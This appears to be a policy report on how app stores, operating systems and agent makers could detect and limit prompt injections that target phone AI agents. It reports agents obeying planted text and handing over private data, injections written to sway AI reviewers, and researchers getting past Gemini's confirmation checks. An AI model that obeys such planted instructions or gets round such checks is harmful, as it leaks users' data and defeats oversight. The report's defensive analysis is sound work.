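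Developers also write some text openly for agents, such as MobileRun's guides and the function descriptions in Android apps. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article about prompt injection, begins with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. This instruction comes from someone other than the user, but it protects the user.

In a study published in April 2026, Google searched the public web for injections and found similar cases. Some websites included instructions for AI systems to add relevant context to summaries. Google classed these as benign "helpful guidance", but noted that the same kind of instruction could become malicious if it added misinformation or sent users to another site.

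Other hidden instructions serve their author without attacking the user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed 15,387 injections on the web. It classed 4,093 as attempts to protect data, such as requests not to train models on a page, and 3,096 as attempts to detect AI visitors. Murray found a research paper with a hidden request meant to expose reviewers who had used a language model.

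A store would have to decide whether to allow instructions for agents in apps. Banning all hidden text would penalize good accessibility work, and banning all text addressed to agents would remove useful guidance. It would be better to judge whether an instruction serves the task the user gave the agent, but that is much harder to do with software.

### Searching for text that addresses an agent

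A text classifier can work on any text the store can collect: text stored in the package, function descriptions, the accessibility tree, and words read from screenshots. Fixed rules pick out candidate passages. A language model then judges whether each one is an instruction to an agent and, if so, whether it suits the app. A person checks the serious cases. The output is a verdict and a reason for each passage.

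Google used roughly this sequence on the web. It searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and finished with human review. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

Khodayari and colleagues measured the same problem when they searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after checking, confirmed 12,075, or 43%. The false matches included tutorials, code examples and news stories. Phrase matching might be more accurate in an app store, because few apps discuss prompt injection, although news and e-book apps would still produce false matches.

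Review that searches for known phrases would also miss a lot. In the combined data of Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The web's injections may be as crude and repetitive as this suggests, but the researchers could only find those that contained the phrases they searched for. They acknowledge that they may have missed instructions in other languages or in unfamiliar wording.

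A language model handles new wording better, but the one Xiong and Zhang audited on ClawHub still missed about four in ten concerning skills. For agents that browse the web through screenshots, *SnapGuard* (2026) looks for unusually smooth images and for text that urges an action. Both tests may work less well on phone apps, because many have plain backgrounds and almost all have buttons that urge an action.

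A classifier mainly fails on instructions that look ordinary. A sentence asking the reader to share a file could be help text or an attack, and the wording alone may not show which. The classifier also can't check text that the store never receives.

### Letting a test agent use the app

A store could instead observe how an agent behaves with the app installed. It would install the app on a test phone filled with decoy contacts, messages and passwords, each with a unique marker, and have an agent carry out ordinary tasks, such as summarising a note. Software would record every action and track where the decoy data went. It would flag the app if the agent opened the contacts app while summarising a note, or if a decoy phone number turned up in a form.

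The closest prototype is SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues built for agent skills. A phone version would be well suited to catching apps that demand private data before letting the agent finish its task. In Wu and colleagues' trials, agents nearly always handed over the data. A store's test agent probably would too, and the marker would then expose the app.

This is also the most promising check for text that appears only when an agent takes over, because the tester is an agent. The agent would still have to operate the app the same way users' agents do. Otherwise, an app could show the text to users' agents but not to the store's.

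The main weakness is that the test agent may not follow the planted instructions. Deivasigamani and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the model. They planted instructions in eight places. With Gemma, the Mobile-Use framework completed the injected task in at least 60% of trials for each place. With Qwen, it never completed the task for six of the eight. A store that tested only with Qwen and flagged only completed attacks would have missed the instructions in those six places.

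Counting partial failures helps because the first unexplained step is already a reason for a store to look closer, even if the theft doesn't succeed. Across its 40 trials, the Qwen version completed the injected task six times but took at least one step towards it 11 times.

Agents may also be easier to lure when they reason more. Li and colleagues tested one agent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four reasoning levels, using apps altered to lure the agent into tapping a particular button. On tasks the apps supported, the agent tapped it in 43% of cases with minimal reasoning and 79% with the most. They suggest that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to treat the planted text as evidence. The test covered one small model in one framework, so the result may not hold generally. But a store that saved money by limiting its test agent's reasoning could miss attacks that work on users'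 agents.

The planted text was fixed before release and did not depend on the user's request, yet it misled agents in 67% of tasks on average. A store would therefore have a good chance of triggering this kind of attack with a few ordinary test tasks. It would still have to recognise that tapping the button was wrong, which is easy if the button sends data somewhere and harder if it only opens another page.

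A test agent that obeys every instruction, as Ji and colleagues suggest, would reduce the misses. On a phone, however, it would also obey advertisements and invitations to share contacts with friends. Honest apps would then be flagged, so someone would have to review the agent's actions.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. SkillDetonate takes 153 seconds per test. At that rate, testing each of Apple's 9.1 million submissions in 2025 once would keep about 44 machines busy all year. Testing each submission on ten tasks with three different agents would take about 1,300 machines, which a company of Apple's size could afford, though phone tasks may take longer.

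### Repeating the checks on published apps

The store can repeat all three checks after publication, on different dates and with different accounts and locations. It would compare the results with those from the original review and investigate any new text or new agent behaviour. Apple already captures the content of published apps at different times, which is part of what these repeat checks would require.

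Web data gives some idea of how long planted instructions last. Khodayari and colleagues found pages with injections in October 2025 and looked up older copies of them in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with archived copies, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, and 66% had one a year earlier. A store that checked every few months would have had several chances to find instructions like these.

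But this method relies on a single snapshot, which is more likely to catch an instruction that stays up for a year than one that lasts a day. The researchers also revisited the 4,608 injections they found in the ordinary elements of web pages. By January 2026, 34% were gone. Some may have disappeared for innocent reasons, such as a job advertisement expiring. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection could remove an instruction much sooner.

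Of the four, only repeated checks can reach content added after approval, such as the user posts in *MIRAGE*. But the store would see only the posts its test accounts can open, so it would miss private messages and shared notes, which it shouldn't be reading anyway.

The main failure is content that an app never shows to the store, however often it checks.

| Check | Text people can't see or don't notice | Text shown only to agents | Text in packages, such as function descriptions |
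|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing screen and tree | Yes, if it is only in the tree; unreliable for faint text in the image | Only if the trigger occurs during the test | No, because there is no screen to compare it with |
| Searching for text addressed to agents | Yes, if the store can collect it and the wording is recognisable | Only if the text is in the package or appears during the test | Yes; this is the best check for it |
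| Test agent with decoy data | Yes, if the agent obeys it | Yes, if the test sets off the trigger and the agent obeys | Yes, if the agent loads the text and obeys it |
| Repeating the checks | Adds text that arrives later | Adds further chances to set off the trigger | Adds text that changes in updates |

### How common such instructions are

Nobody has published a count of these instructions in app stores, so the best available evidence comes from the web. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the people responsible seemed to be individual website authors running experiments or playing jokes. Google did not find many attacks that used the more advanced methods researchers had published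 in 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so we can't tell whether this means dozens more or thousands. Google searched only for known phrases, and its study left out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in their sample of Common Crawl, or about one page in 124,000. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in their full data tried to steal information. These are minimum figures, because they searched only for known phrases and couldn't find text that a site shows only to AI agents.

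In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections, while comments and other user interactions accounted for less than 2%. A similar split in apps would be encouraging for stores, because they deal directly with developers but not with strangers who post comments. However, the archive lacks the sites where strangers post most, so the true share from users is probably higher.

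The sources disagree about how often people hide the text. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of injections were not visible to someone viewing the page. Unit 42 found that 38% of its own company's detections were in visible plain text. The two datasets differ a lot, and about half of the injections in the first were in technical headers that neither browsers nor phone apps show to users. If Unit 42's figure is closer to what attackers would do in apps, even a perfect comparison of the screen with the accessibility tree would miss more than a third of the instructions.

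Publishing an app also takes more effort than putting up a web page, which anyone can do as a joke, and attracts people who expect to profit. The apps that Apple removed in 2025 for changing after approval equalled about 0.6% of that year's submissions. Instructions for agents could become similarly common if they were as profitable as those changes.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when bad submissions are rare. Let $b$ be the share of submissions that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

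$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose that 0.1% of Apple's 9.1 million submissions, or 9,100, contain harmful instructions for agents. A check with SkillDetonate's benchmark rates, 97% detection and 2% false positives, would catch about 8,800 of them. It would also flag about 182,000 harmless submissions, so under 5% of its flags would be correct.

A second check on the flagged submissions can change this dramatically, as can testing only a riskier group.

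| Illustrative approach | Bad submissions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on everything | 8,800 | 182,000 | 4.6% |
| A second check with the same rates and independent errors | 8,600 | 3,600 | 70% |
| A second check that repeats a fifth of the first check's false alarms | 8,600 | 36,000 | 19% |
| One check on the riskiest 5% of submissions, if they include 80% of the bad ones | 7,100 | 9,000 | 44% |

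The 70% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. An app with unusual but honest guidance for agents might confuse both. The checks should therefore work in different ways. A text classifier followed by a test agent is better than two classifiers, because the test agent may ignore the odd wording and finish its task.

Testing a smaller group has a different drawback. In the example, the store never tests 1,820 bad submissions because they fall outside the riskiest 5%. Attackers would also try to stay out of the group once they worked out how the store chose it. A group based on what agents can do is harder to avoid than one based on the developer's history, because an attacker who wants to reach agents has to publish an app that agents use.

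A lower false-positive rate would also help. With Murray's 0.09% in place of 2%, a single check on everything would produce about 8,400 false alarms, and roughly half of its flags would be correct. However, that rate comes from research papers, which have little reason to contain hidden text, while phone apps contain a lot of it.

False alarms do much less harm if a flag leads to a closer look rather than automatic rejection. Automatically rejecting all 191,000 submissions flagged by the single check would wrongly reject 182,000, adding nearly 9% to the 2.1 million that Apple rejected in 2025. If reviewers instead spent 15 minutes on each flag, the work would take about 23 full-time reviewers, and Apple already has over 500. However, reviewers who find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20 may stop looking carefully.

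All of this depends on the assumed 0.1%. If harmful instructions were as rare in submissions as confirmed injections are on web pages, there would be about 73 bad submissions a year. One check would catch 71 of them but also raise 182,000 false alarms. Even after a second, fully independent check, under 2% of the remaining flags would be correct. If harmful instructions are that rare, testing the apps that agents use most would make more sense than screening everything.

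### When the reviewing model is the target

A store that uses a language model to look for injections has to feed attackers' text to that model. This is a near-term problem because Apple and Google already use AI in app review.

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a case from advertising, which it described in more detail the following March. A scam page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page also contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world example of a malicious injection designed to get past such a reviewer.

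The article says that Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed system, although its heading calls this one a "bypass". So the case shows that somebody thought the attack was worth trying. Attempts like this made up 9.5% of the attacker aims in Unit 42's data, the third most common category. Unit 42's company sells protection against such attacks and so has some interest in making them sound serious, but the hidden text in the scam page is hard to explain as anything other than an attempt at one.

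Other automated reviewers have also faced text written to sway them. Most of the 113 documents in Murray's test were CVs and research papers. Almost all of the CVs told a language model to recommend the candidate, and many of the papers seemed designed to get a good review.

A model can also flag an injection and still follow it. This happened in six of 5,200 runs when Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained injections. That is rare, and a summariser isn't a security reviewer, but it shows that a warning in a model's answer doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Saha and colleagues had a more reassuring result when they tried to persuade their copy of ClawHub's reviewer to give a favourable verdict, which had little effect.

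A store can limit the damage from text that fools its reviewing model by letting the model raise concerns but not dismiss those from other checks. An attacker could then only stop the model from raising concerns of its own. Text addressed to a reviewer can also be a warning sign. An honest developer might include guidance for agents, but has very little reason to hide text telling a reviewing system to approve the app. A store could send every such case to a person without creating much extra work.

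The decoy-data test is harder to manipulate because ordinary software can record that a marked phone number left the test phone, and the app's wording can't change that record.

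## What operating systems and agents can stop after review

App review can't check a note that a stranger shares with the user after the app is approved. Once such text is on the phone, what happens depends on the agent and the operating system.

Suppose the shared note contains an instruction to email all of the user's notes to the stranger. The notes app is legitimate, so Play Protect has no malicious app to find. (A dishonest developer wouldn't need the agent, because the app already holds the notes and could upload them.) When the user asks the phone's agent to summarise the notes, the attack has to get through four steps.

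| Step | What could stop or limit the attack |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the shared note | Hiding sensitive details, which limits what can leak |
| 2. The agent decides whether to obey it | Labelling the note as untrusted |
| 3. The agent opens the email app | Limiting the agent to the notes app |
| 4. The agent tries to send the notes | An automatic check, or a confirmation by the user |

Apple's developer session *Secure your app* (2026) calls this action poisoning, because the attacker changes which action the agent takes. In data poisoning, the agent takes the action the user wanted, but with a detail changed. If the user had asked the agent to email the notes to a colleague, the attacker would only need to change the address. Data poisoning is harder to stop, because the agent needs the email app and the user expects an email.

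Apple tells developers that solving indirect prompt injection is still "an active research area". It advises them to list the outside content their model reads and the damage each of its actions could do. It also recommends starting with protections that work the same way every time, then adding those that depend on a model's judgement.

### Labelling where text comes from

Android Developers recommends that app makers label outside text as untrusted, which means putting markers around it and telling the model to treat everything between them as data. Developers should also neutralise any copies of the markers inside the text, so that it can't end the marked block early. Apple recommends labelling too, but warns that an attacker can write an injection that negates the label.

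*Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* tested two kinds of labelling on its 40 attack cases. One added a statement to the user's request identifying it as the genuine command, and the other added a rule to the agent's standing instructions. The tests apparently used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, since nearly all the results without labelling match the study's main GPT-4o results.

| Protection | Openly harmful instructions that entered the plan | Harmless-looking instructions that entered the plan | All instructions that entered the plan | All actions completed |
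|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| Statement in the user's request | 7.1% | 12.5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Rule in the agent's instructions | 4.2% | 31.25% | 15% | 7.5% |

The 62.5% is almost certainly a mistake, because the total of 82.5% requires a figure of about 94%, which the main results give. In the totals, which are more reliable, the agent completed the attacker's action in 30 of the 40 cases without labelling and in 3 with either kind of labelling.

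However, the study does not report any attempt to rewrite the attacks to get around the labels, and the tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that a model that resists most fixed attacks can still fail when the attacker keeps revising the text. The labels also stated that any instructions in the screenshot came from an attacker. That was true in these tests, but a real notes app may contain a to-do list that the user wants the agent to work through. The study does not report whether an agent given these labels could still do ordinary tasks.

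Labelling adds almost no overhead, so agents should use it. In the notes example, though, it makes the agent less likely to obey but doesn't guarantee that it won't. An instruction to send an email also looks harmless, and the rule in the agent's own instructions worked less well against harmless-looking ones.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent needs access only to the notes app to write a summary. If it can't open the email app, it can't send anything, even if it tries to follow the instructions in the note. This protection doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

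According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini can access only the apps the user allows. Android's limit of six apps per session would still let an agent use both notes and email, so the permission needs to fit the task. Google has also promised a setting that turns on automation for specific apps. If a user turned it on for both notes and email, the agent could reach both unless the phone narrowed access for each task.

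Many useful requests need two apps. Android Developers gives the example of finding a recipe in an email and adding the ingredients to a shopping list. An agent could do this safely if it could read email but not send it. Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing* reports that Chrome similarly separates the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also act.

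Google says that it is still building Android's new defences against prompt injection and that they will resemble Chrome's. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) found it unclear which of the announced technologies protected which features.

An instruction can also take effect later if the agent saves it to long-term memory. Blocking the email app today won't help when the user asks the agent to send an email tomorrow. The phone would need to control what the agent saves to memory from outside text, as well as which apps it can open.

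Hiding data from the agent limits the damage if everything else fails. Apple recommends replacing sensitive details with a placeholder before the model receives the text, so that an attacker can't extract them from the model. Android Developers suggests giving a model a function that looks up one contact rather than giving it the whole contact list. In the notes example, the agent has to read the notes, so the phone can't hide them, but it could remove a card number if the software recognised it.

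### Named actions instead of screens

Apple's App Intents work much like Android's AppFunctions. The agent calls an action the developer has defined, such as "create note", instead of operating the screen. An action that follows one of Apple's templates, called schemas, becomes available to Siri.

This prevents several of the attacks described earlier. An agent that never looks at the screen doesn't see faint text, fake dialog boxes or text that exists only in the accessibility tree, and it makes no taps for an app to misdirect. The request also has a fixed form, with the recipient of an email in its own field, for example, so the operating system can examine it before anything happens.

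Apple's system rates the risk of each action, partly from the action's schema. For example, deleting photos is riskier than setting a timer. The system combines this rating with its current state and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. If the user declines, the action doesn't run.

But a function that fetches notes still has to return their text, so the stranger's note would reach the agent with its instruction intact, just as it would if the agent read it on the screen. The same is true of the email summaries in Android's recipe example.

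Apple describes how an injection could make the agent create a timer with an instruction as its label. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the label enters a new conversation. Apple therefore doesn't fully exempt timers from confirmation, even though they look harmless.

These systems also cover only part of what agents do. AppFunctions requires Android 16 or later, and Android lets only authorised system assistants call other apps' functions. Developers who want Gemini to use their app's functions must apply to join a preview and submit the app through a Google console. Until the connected app is published, only testers chosen by the developer can use it through Gemini. InfoQ (2026) explains that agents fall back on operating the screen when an app lacks AppFunctions, so attacks through the screen remain possible.

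*iOS 27 Security* (Snyder, 2026) lists reading messages, making payments and controlling physical devices among the actions that apps can offer Siri. Snyder, whose company sells app security testing, warns that these actions all work from a locked phone unless the developer requires the user to unlock it. But Apple says its schemas have default rules about unlocking, which developers can make stricter but not weaker, so Snyder's warning applies better to actions that developers design without a schema.

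### Asking the user

The phone could ask the user before the agent sends the email. Android Developers advises app makers to require human approval before a model sends messages, makes purchases or changes settings. Google says Gemini is designed to ask before purchases, but doesn't say in its announcement that Gemini will ask before sending emails. Apple shows developers how to block every action until the user agrees.

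The agent must not be able to answer permission requests itself. In the trials with apps that demanded private data, agents readily tapped "Allow".

Software can ensure that users are asked to approve an agent's action, but not that they consider the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

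| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

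The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but more informative prompts clearly did better than the short description. In the notes example, "Send all 43 of your notes to an address you have never used?" would be a better prompt than "Send email?" because it would give the user a reason to stop.

Even with the best prompt, users approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If the agent obeyed the note half the time and users approved 55% of the resulting requests, about 27% of attacks would succeed. The best prompt would reduce that to about 12%, and preventing the agent from opening the email app would reduce it to zero.

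People may be less careful in everyday use, when nearly every request is safe. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the tool, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

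Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans the tool asked them to approve. They may pay more attention to a question that is less frequent and easier to judge.

Asking users for permission less often isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the seven overreaching actions. People who first set their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but let through 60%. They had mostly chosen "ask" as the rule, and then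 approved the actions when asked.

None of these experiments tested a phone's built-in assistant or directly measured whether people read the prompts. Some participants may have read a request carefully and still misjudged it.

Many users also turn off confirmations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them.

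Users are unlikely to notice an attack without a prompt. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. Users watching Android's live view of a task will therefore probably catch few attacks.

### Checking the action automatically

A separate program can compare each planned action with the user's request. Particle.news reports that Chrome uses a second Gemini model for this, which can veto the action. The model receives only a description of the planned action, so text on a web page can't easily mislead it. On a phone, a similar check should flag an email to a stranger when the user asked only for a summary of notes.

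The evidence for such checks is promising but mixed. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the testers blocked. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file an agent creates, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. With one agent, letting the monitor block actions cut the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

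In Yan's experiment, however, about 46% of the actions beyond the user's request went through under automated review, which was no better than asking people every time. The kind of action probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, while Yan used everyday actions that users often want, such as spending money or sending information.

The same difficulty arises if the user did ask for an email and the note changed only the address, because the action still matches the request. To detect that the address came from the note and not from the user, the check would have to track where data came from, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does.

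### How built-in assistants have held up

Google's Gemini assistant already had several of these protections when researchers at the security company SafeBreach got past them. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes two. One blocked unusual actions immediately after Gemini read an email, and the researchers got around it by delaying the action. The other checked that the user had asked for an action before Gemini used certain tools. The researchers got around it by getting the user to say "yes" to an innocent question, which Gemini also took as approval of an instruction the user hadn't understood.

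The planted text arrived in notifications from ordinary messaging apps, so the attacker didn't need a malicious app. Gemini could then open a smart home's windows, start a video call or save the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory, which all devices on the account share. SafeBreach (2026) says it could reproduce almost all the harmful effects that people assumed Google had fixed after SafeBreach's earlier research. Google has since fixed the new flaws, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

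This is the closest real case to the notes example, and it shows that a confirmation has to be tied to one specific action. Kaspersky's account gives no success rate, so we can't tell from it how often such attacks would work.

Researchers at RSAC got the small language model that runs on Apple's devices to produce text of their choice in 76 of 100 trials, according to 9to5Mac. They did not test whether the model would take actions on a phone. They told Apple in October 2025, and Fox News reports that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4.

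The most encouraging results come from coding agents. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic check on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% without one. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well attacks adapted to the newer ones would work. Neither Apple's session nor Google's announcement gives a comparable figure for Siri or Gemini on a phone.

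## Which duties are realistic, and for whom

Apple plans to let any developer connect an app to Siri, and to accept such apps in the App Store from spring 2027. Its *Siri AI is now open to all developers* announced a preview in autumn 2026, with usage policies to follow later, so Apple still has to decide what an app may tell an AI agent. Apple and Google wrote their existing store rules with human users in mind, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which run directories of add-ons for their agents, have already written rules about text that agents read.

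### What the stores already ban

Apple's ban on hidden features became guideline 2.5.19 on 16 October 2026. Under the April 2026 version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, developers already had to leave out "any hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and describe every new feature specifically in their notes for the reviewer. Apple calls the new guideline a clarification. It can remove an app that misrepresents itself during review and then changes, and expel the developer. According to すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策。開発者ごと追放することが決定、App Store審査ガイドラインに追加* (2026), a report by a Japanese phone news site, an app's functions must also be clear to both users and reviewers, and Apple can remove an app that hides undocumented functions in the program, for example by scrambling the code.

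Apple's Guideline 2.5.19 covers instructions aimed at agents, but only by implication. A sentence that makes the user's agent copy a number from the contacts app changes what the app does, and the user can't see it. A developer could argue that the sentence is content, not a feature, but Apple would probably win because it both writes and interprets the rules. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, as saying he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps.

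Google Play's ban uses almost the same words. The April 2025 text of Google's *Deceptive Behavior* policy requires an app's functions to be reasonably clear to users and bans hidden, dormant or undocumented features. Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy also prohibits unauthorised interference with other apps on the phone, which would cover an instruction that sends an agent into the contacts app. Again, both policies apply to content aimed at agents only by implication.

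Google's rules on accessibility services govern apps that read or control other apps' screens. Such an app must generally explain why it needs this access and get the user's consent. The rules don't cover an app that puts an instruction in its own accessibility tree, because that requires no special access. They are more relevant to agents. For example, an app can mark a screen as protected from capture, and other apps must respect the mark. Google exempts accessibility tools, provided they don't send the protected content off the phone, so an agent that sent the screen to a model in the cloud couldn't rely on the exemption.

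OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that expressly cover instructions to agents. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban descriptions of plugins (add-ons for ChatGPT or Codex) that conceal behaviour, override safeguards or direct unauthorised data transfers, even in encoded form. They also ban descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin over another. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy bans "hidden, obfuscated, or encoded instructions". It also bans add-ons that direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, which would exclude the Moltbook skill that downloaded its instructions on every run. Both companies ban advertising in add-ons, so money-radar, the skill that sold biased financial advice, would probably break their rules even though it contains nothing hidden.

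A clear rule doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Anthropic automatically scans each connector (an add-on that links Claude to an outside service) and lists it with a "Community" label by default. Reviewers test a connector's tools only if it enters "Verified" review. OpenAI automatically scans skills and requires developers to verify their identity. It also requires a tool's answers to contain only relevant data, but the developer's server can change those answers after the scan.

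### What EU and UK law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online marketplaces, including app stores, to collect the identity and contact details of traders who sell to people in the EU. According to Apple's *Upcoming Requirements*, developers have had to give Apple their trader status before they can submit updates in the EU since October 2024. The MySupport case suggests that collecting these details probably helps investigators more than it stops attackers.

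The act also requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content and deal with them diligently and in good time, but it sets no deadline. An instruction that makes an agent steal data is almost certainly illegal, but one that makes it recommend a particular bank is harder to classify.

Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission put the App Store and Google Play in this group in 2023. The act doesn't mention AI agents, but the risks it lists include illegal content and harm to privacy and consumer protection. The Commission could therefore press both companies to cover agent-only content in their next assessments without a new law. Smaller stores and most skill marketplaces would not have this duty.

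The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on services to monitor everything they store or to search actively for illegal activity. A law requiring app stores to search every app for illegal instructions might conflict with this, so a duty to test a defined group of apps looks safer.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on manufacturers, including makers of operating systems, makers of agents installed on a device, and developers who supply apps commercially. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

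The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, so an agent that obeys planted text probably has one. A dishonest app developer is unlikely to report an attack, so the report would have to come from the agent's maker. But the maker must report only if it has reliable evidence of real exploitation, and SafeBreach's demonstrations against Gemini would not have been enough by themselves. Reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so an app store might never learn which app contained the text.

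Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so regulators will have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Presumably they won't read the duty so literally that it keeps every AI agent off the EU market.

In 2022, the UK government introduced a voluntary code of practice for app store operators and developers. Under the code, stores should check apps for security problems, give users and researchers a way to report malicious apps, and remove an app within 48 hours of verifying that it is clearly malicious. The definition of a malicious app includes one that illegally takes a user's data, money or control of their device, outside the app's understood purpose, so an app that hijacks an agent to steal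 data would fit. Because the 48 hours start only after verification, Apple could have met the deadline even though it removed MySupport six days after the first report, if verification took four of those days.

### Three tests for a duty

None of these laws was designed for agent-only content, so it makes sense to judge possible duties on their merits. A duty is realistic if somebody can observe a breach, the party bound by it can prevent the harm, and compliance doesn't cost too much.

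| Duty | On whom | Can somebody observe a breach? | Can that party prevent the harm? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undisclosed instructions to agents | Developers | Yes, once somebody obtains the text | Yes for their own text, partly for users' posts | Very low for honest developers |
| Testing high-risk apps with an agent | Stores | Through an audit | Partly | Moderate |
| Rechecks after changes | Stores | Through an audit | Partly | Moderate |
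| Deadlines for answering reports | Stores | Yes, the person who reported can | Only further harm | Low to moderate |
| Removal across linked accounts | Stores | Partly, if similar apps remain | Partly | Low for stores, high for wrongly linked developers |
| Published miss rates | Stores | Yes | Not directly | Moderate |
| Labelling outside text | Agent makers | By testing or inspecting the agent | Partly | Very low |
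| Leaving permission requests to the user | Operating system and agent makers | Yes, on any phone | Yes for permissions | Low, but users see more prompts |

### Banning undisclosed instructions

The rule should ban undisclosed instructions rather than hidden text, because a ban on hidden text might lead developers who fear rejection to leave out screen-reader labels. A label normally describes something on the screen, such as a button, while an instruction to open the contacts app and copy a number does not. Some labels do contain instructions, such as how to activate a control, so the rule should exempt text that helps someone use the element it belongs to.

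Developers could disclose everything else in a form when they submit the app. Most would tick a box to confirm that the app contains no instructions for agents, and the rest would paste in the text and explain its purpose. Apple has recently shown that it can collect declarations from every developer fairly quickly. It was due to add questions about location sharing and dating features to its age-rating form on 16 November 2026, and it gave developers until 12 January to answer them for all their apps.

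An attacker would lie on the form, but the lie would make enforcement easier because the store would only have to prove that the developer had failed to declare an instruction, not that the instruction was malicious or had harmed anyone. This would help most with borderline cases, such as a shopping app that quietly prompts agents to favour its own brand. The form wouldn't help the store find text that the app fetches later from a server.

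Small developers have some reason to worry about another vague rule. In *Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for “Hidden Features”*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a social alarm clock disputes Apple's claim that the app had hidden features. In another post, *My app rejected under Guideline 5.6 for “Developer Code of Conduct”*, a developer says they removed redundant code and anything else that might look like hidden functionality, but the app was rejected again almost immediately. After the developer asked for a phone call, Apple said the issue "is addressed".

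Developers' accounts of rejections are one-sided, and people whose apps pass without trouble rarely post about it. Still, rejections take up a lot of a solo developer's time. Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026) is one developer's log of 13 rejections from the App Store and four from Google Play. Seven of Apple's 13 concerned the names, words and pictures in the store listing, so a new form about agents would probably lead to some rejections over wording too.

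The penalties can be much worse than a delay. Shoemaker describes a developer whose account Apple terminated for manipulative or misleading behaviour. According to him, Apple's letter didn't cite an app, version, date or screenshot. He says a separate fraud team used to handle such terminations, but App Review has been issuing them itself since about mid-2026, with no apparent oversight. He is a critic describing letters he has seen, so this doesn't show how often such terminations happen.

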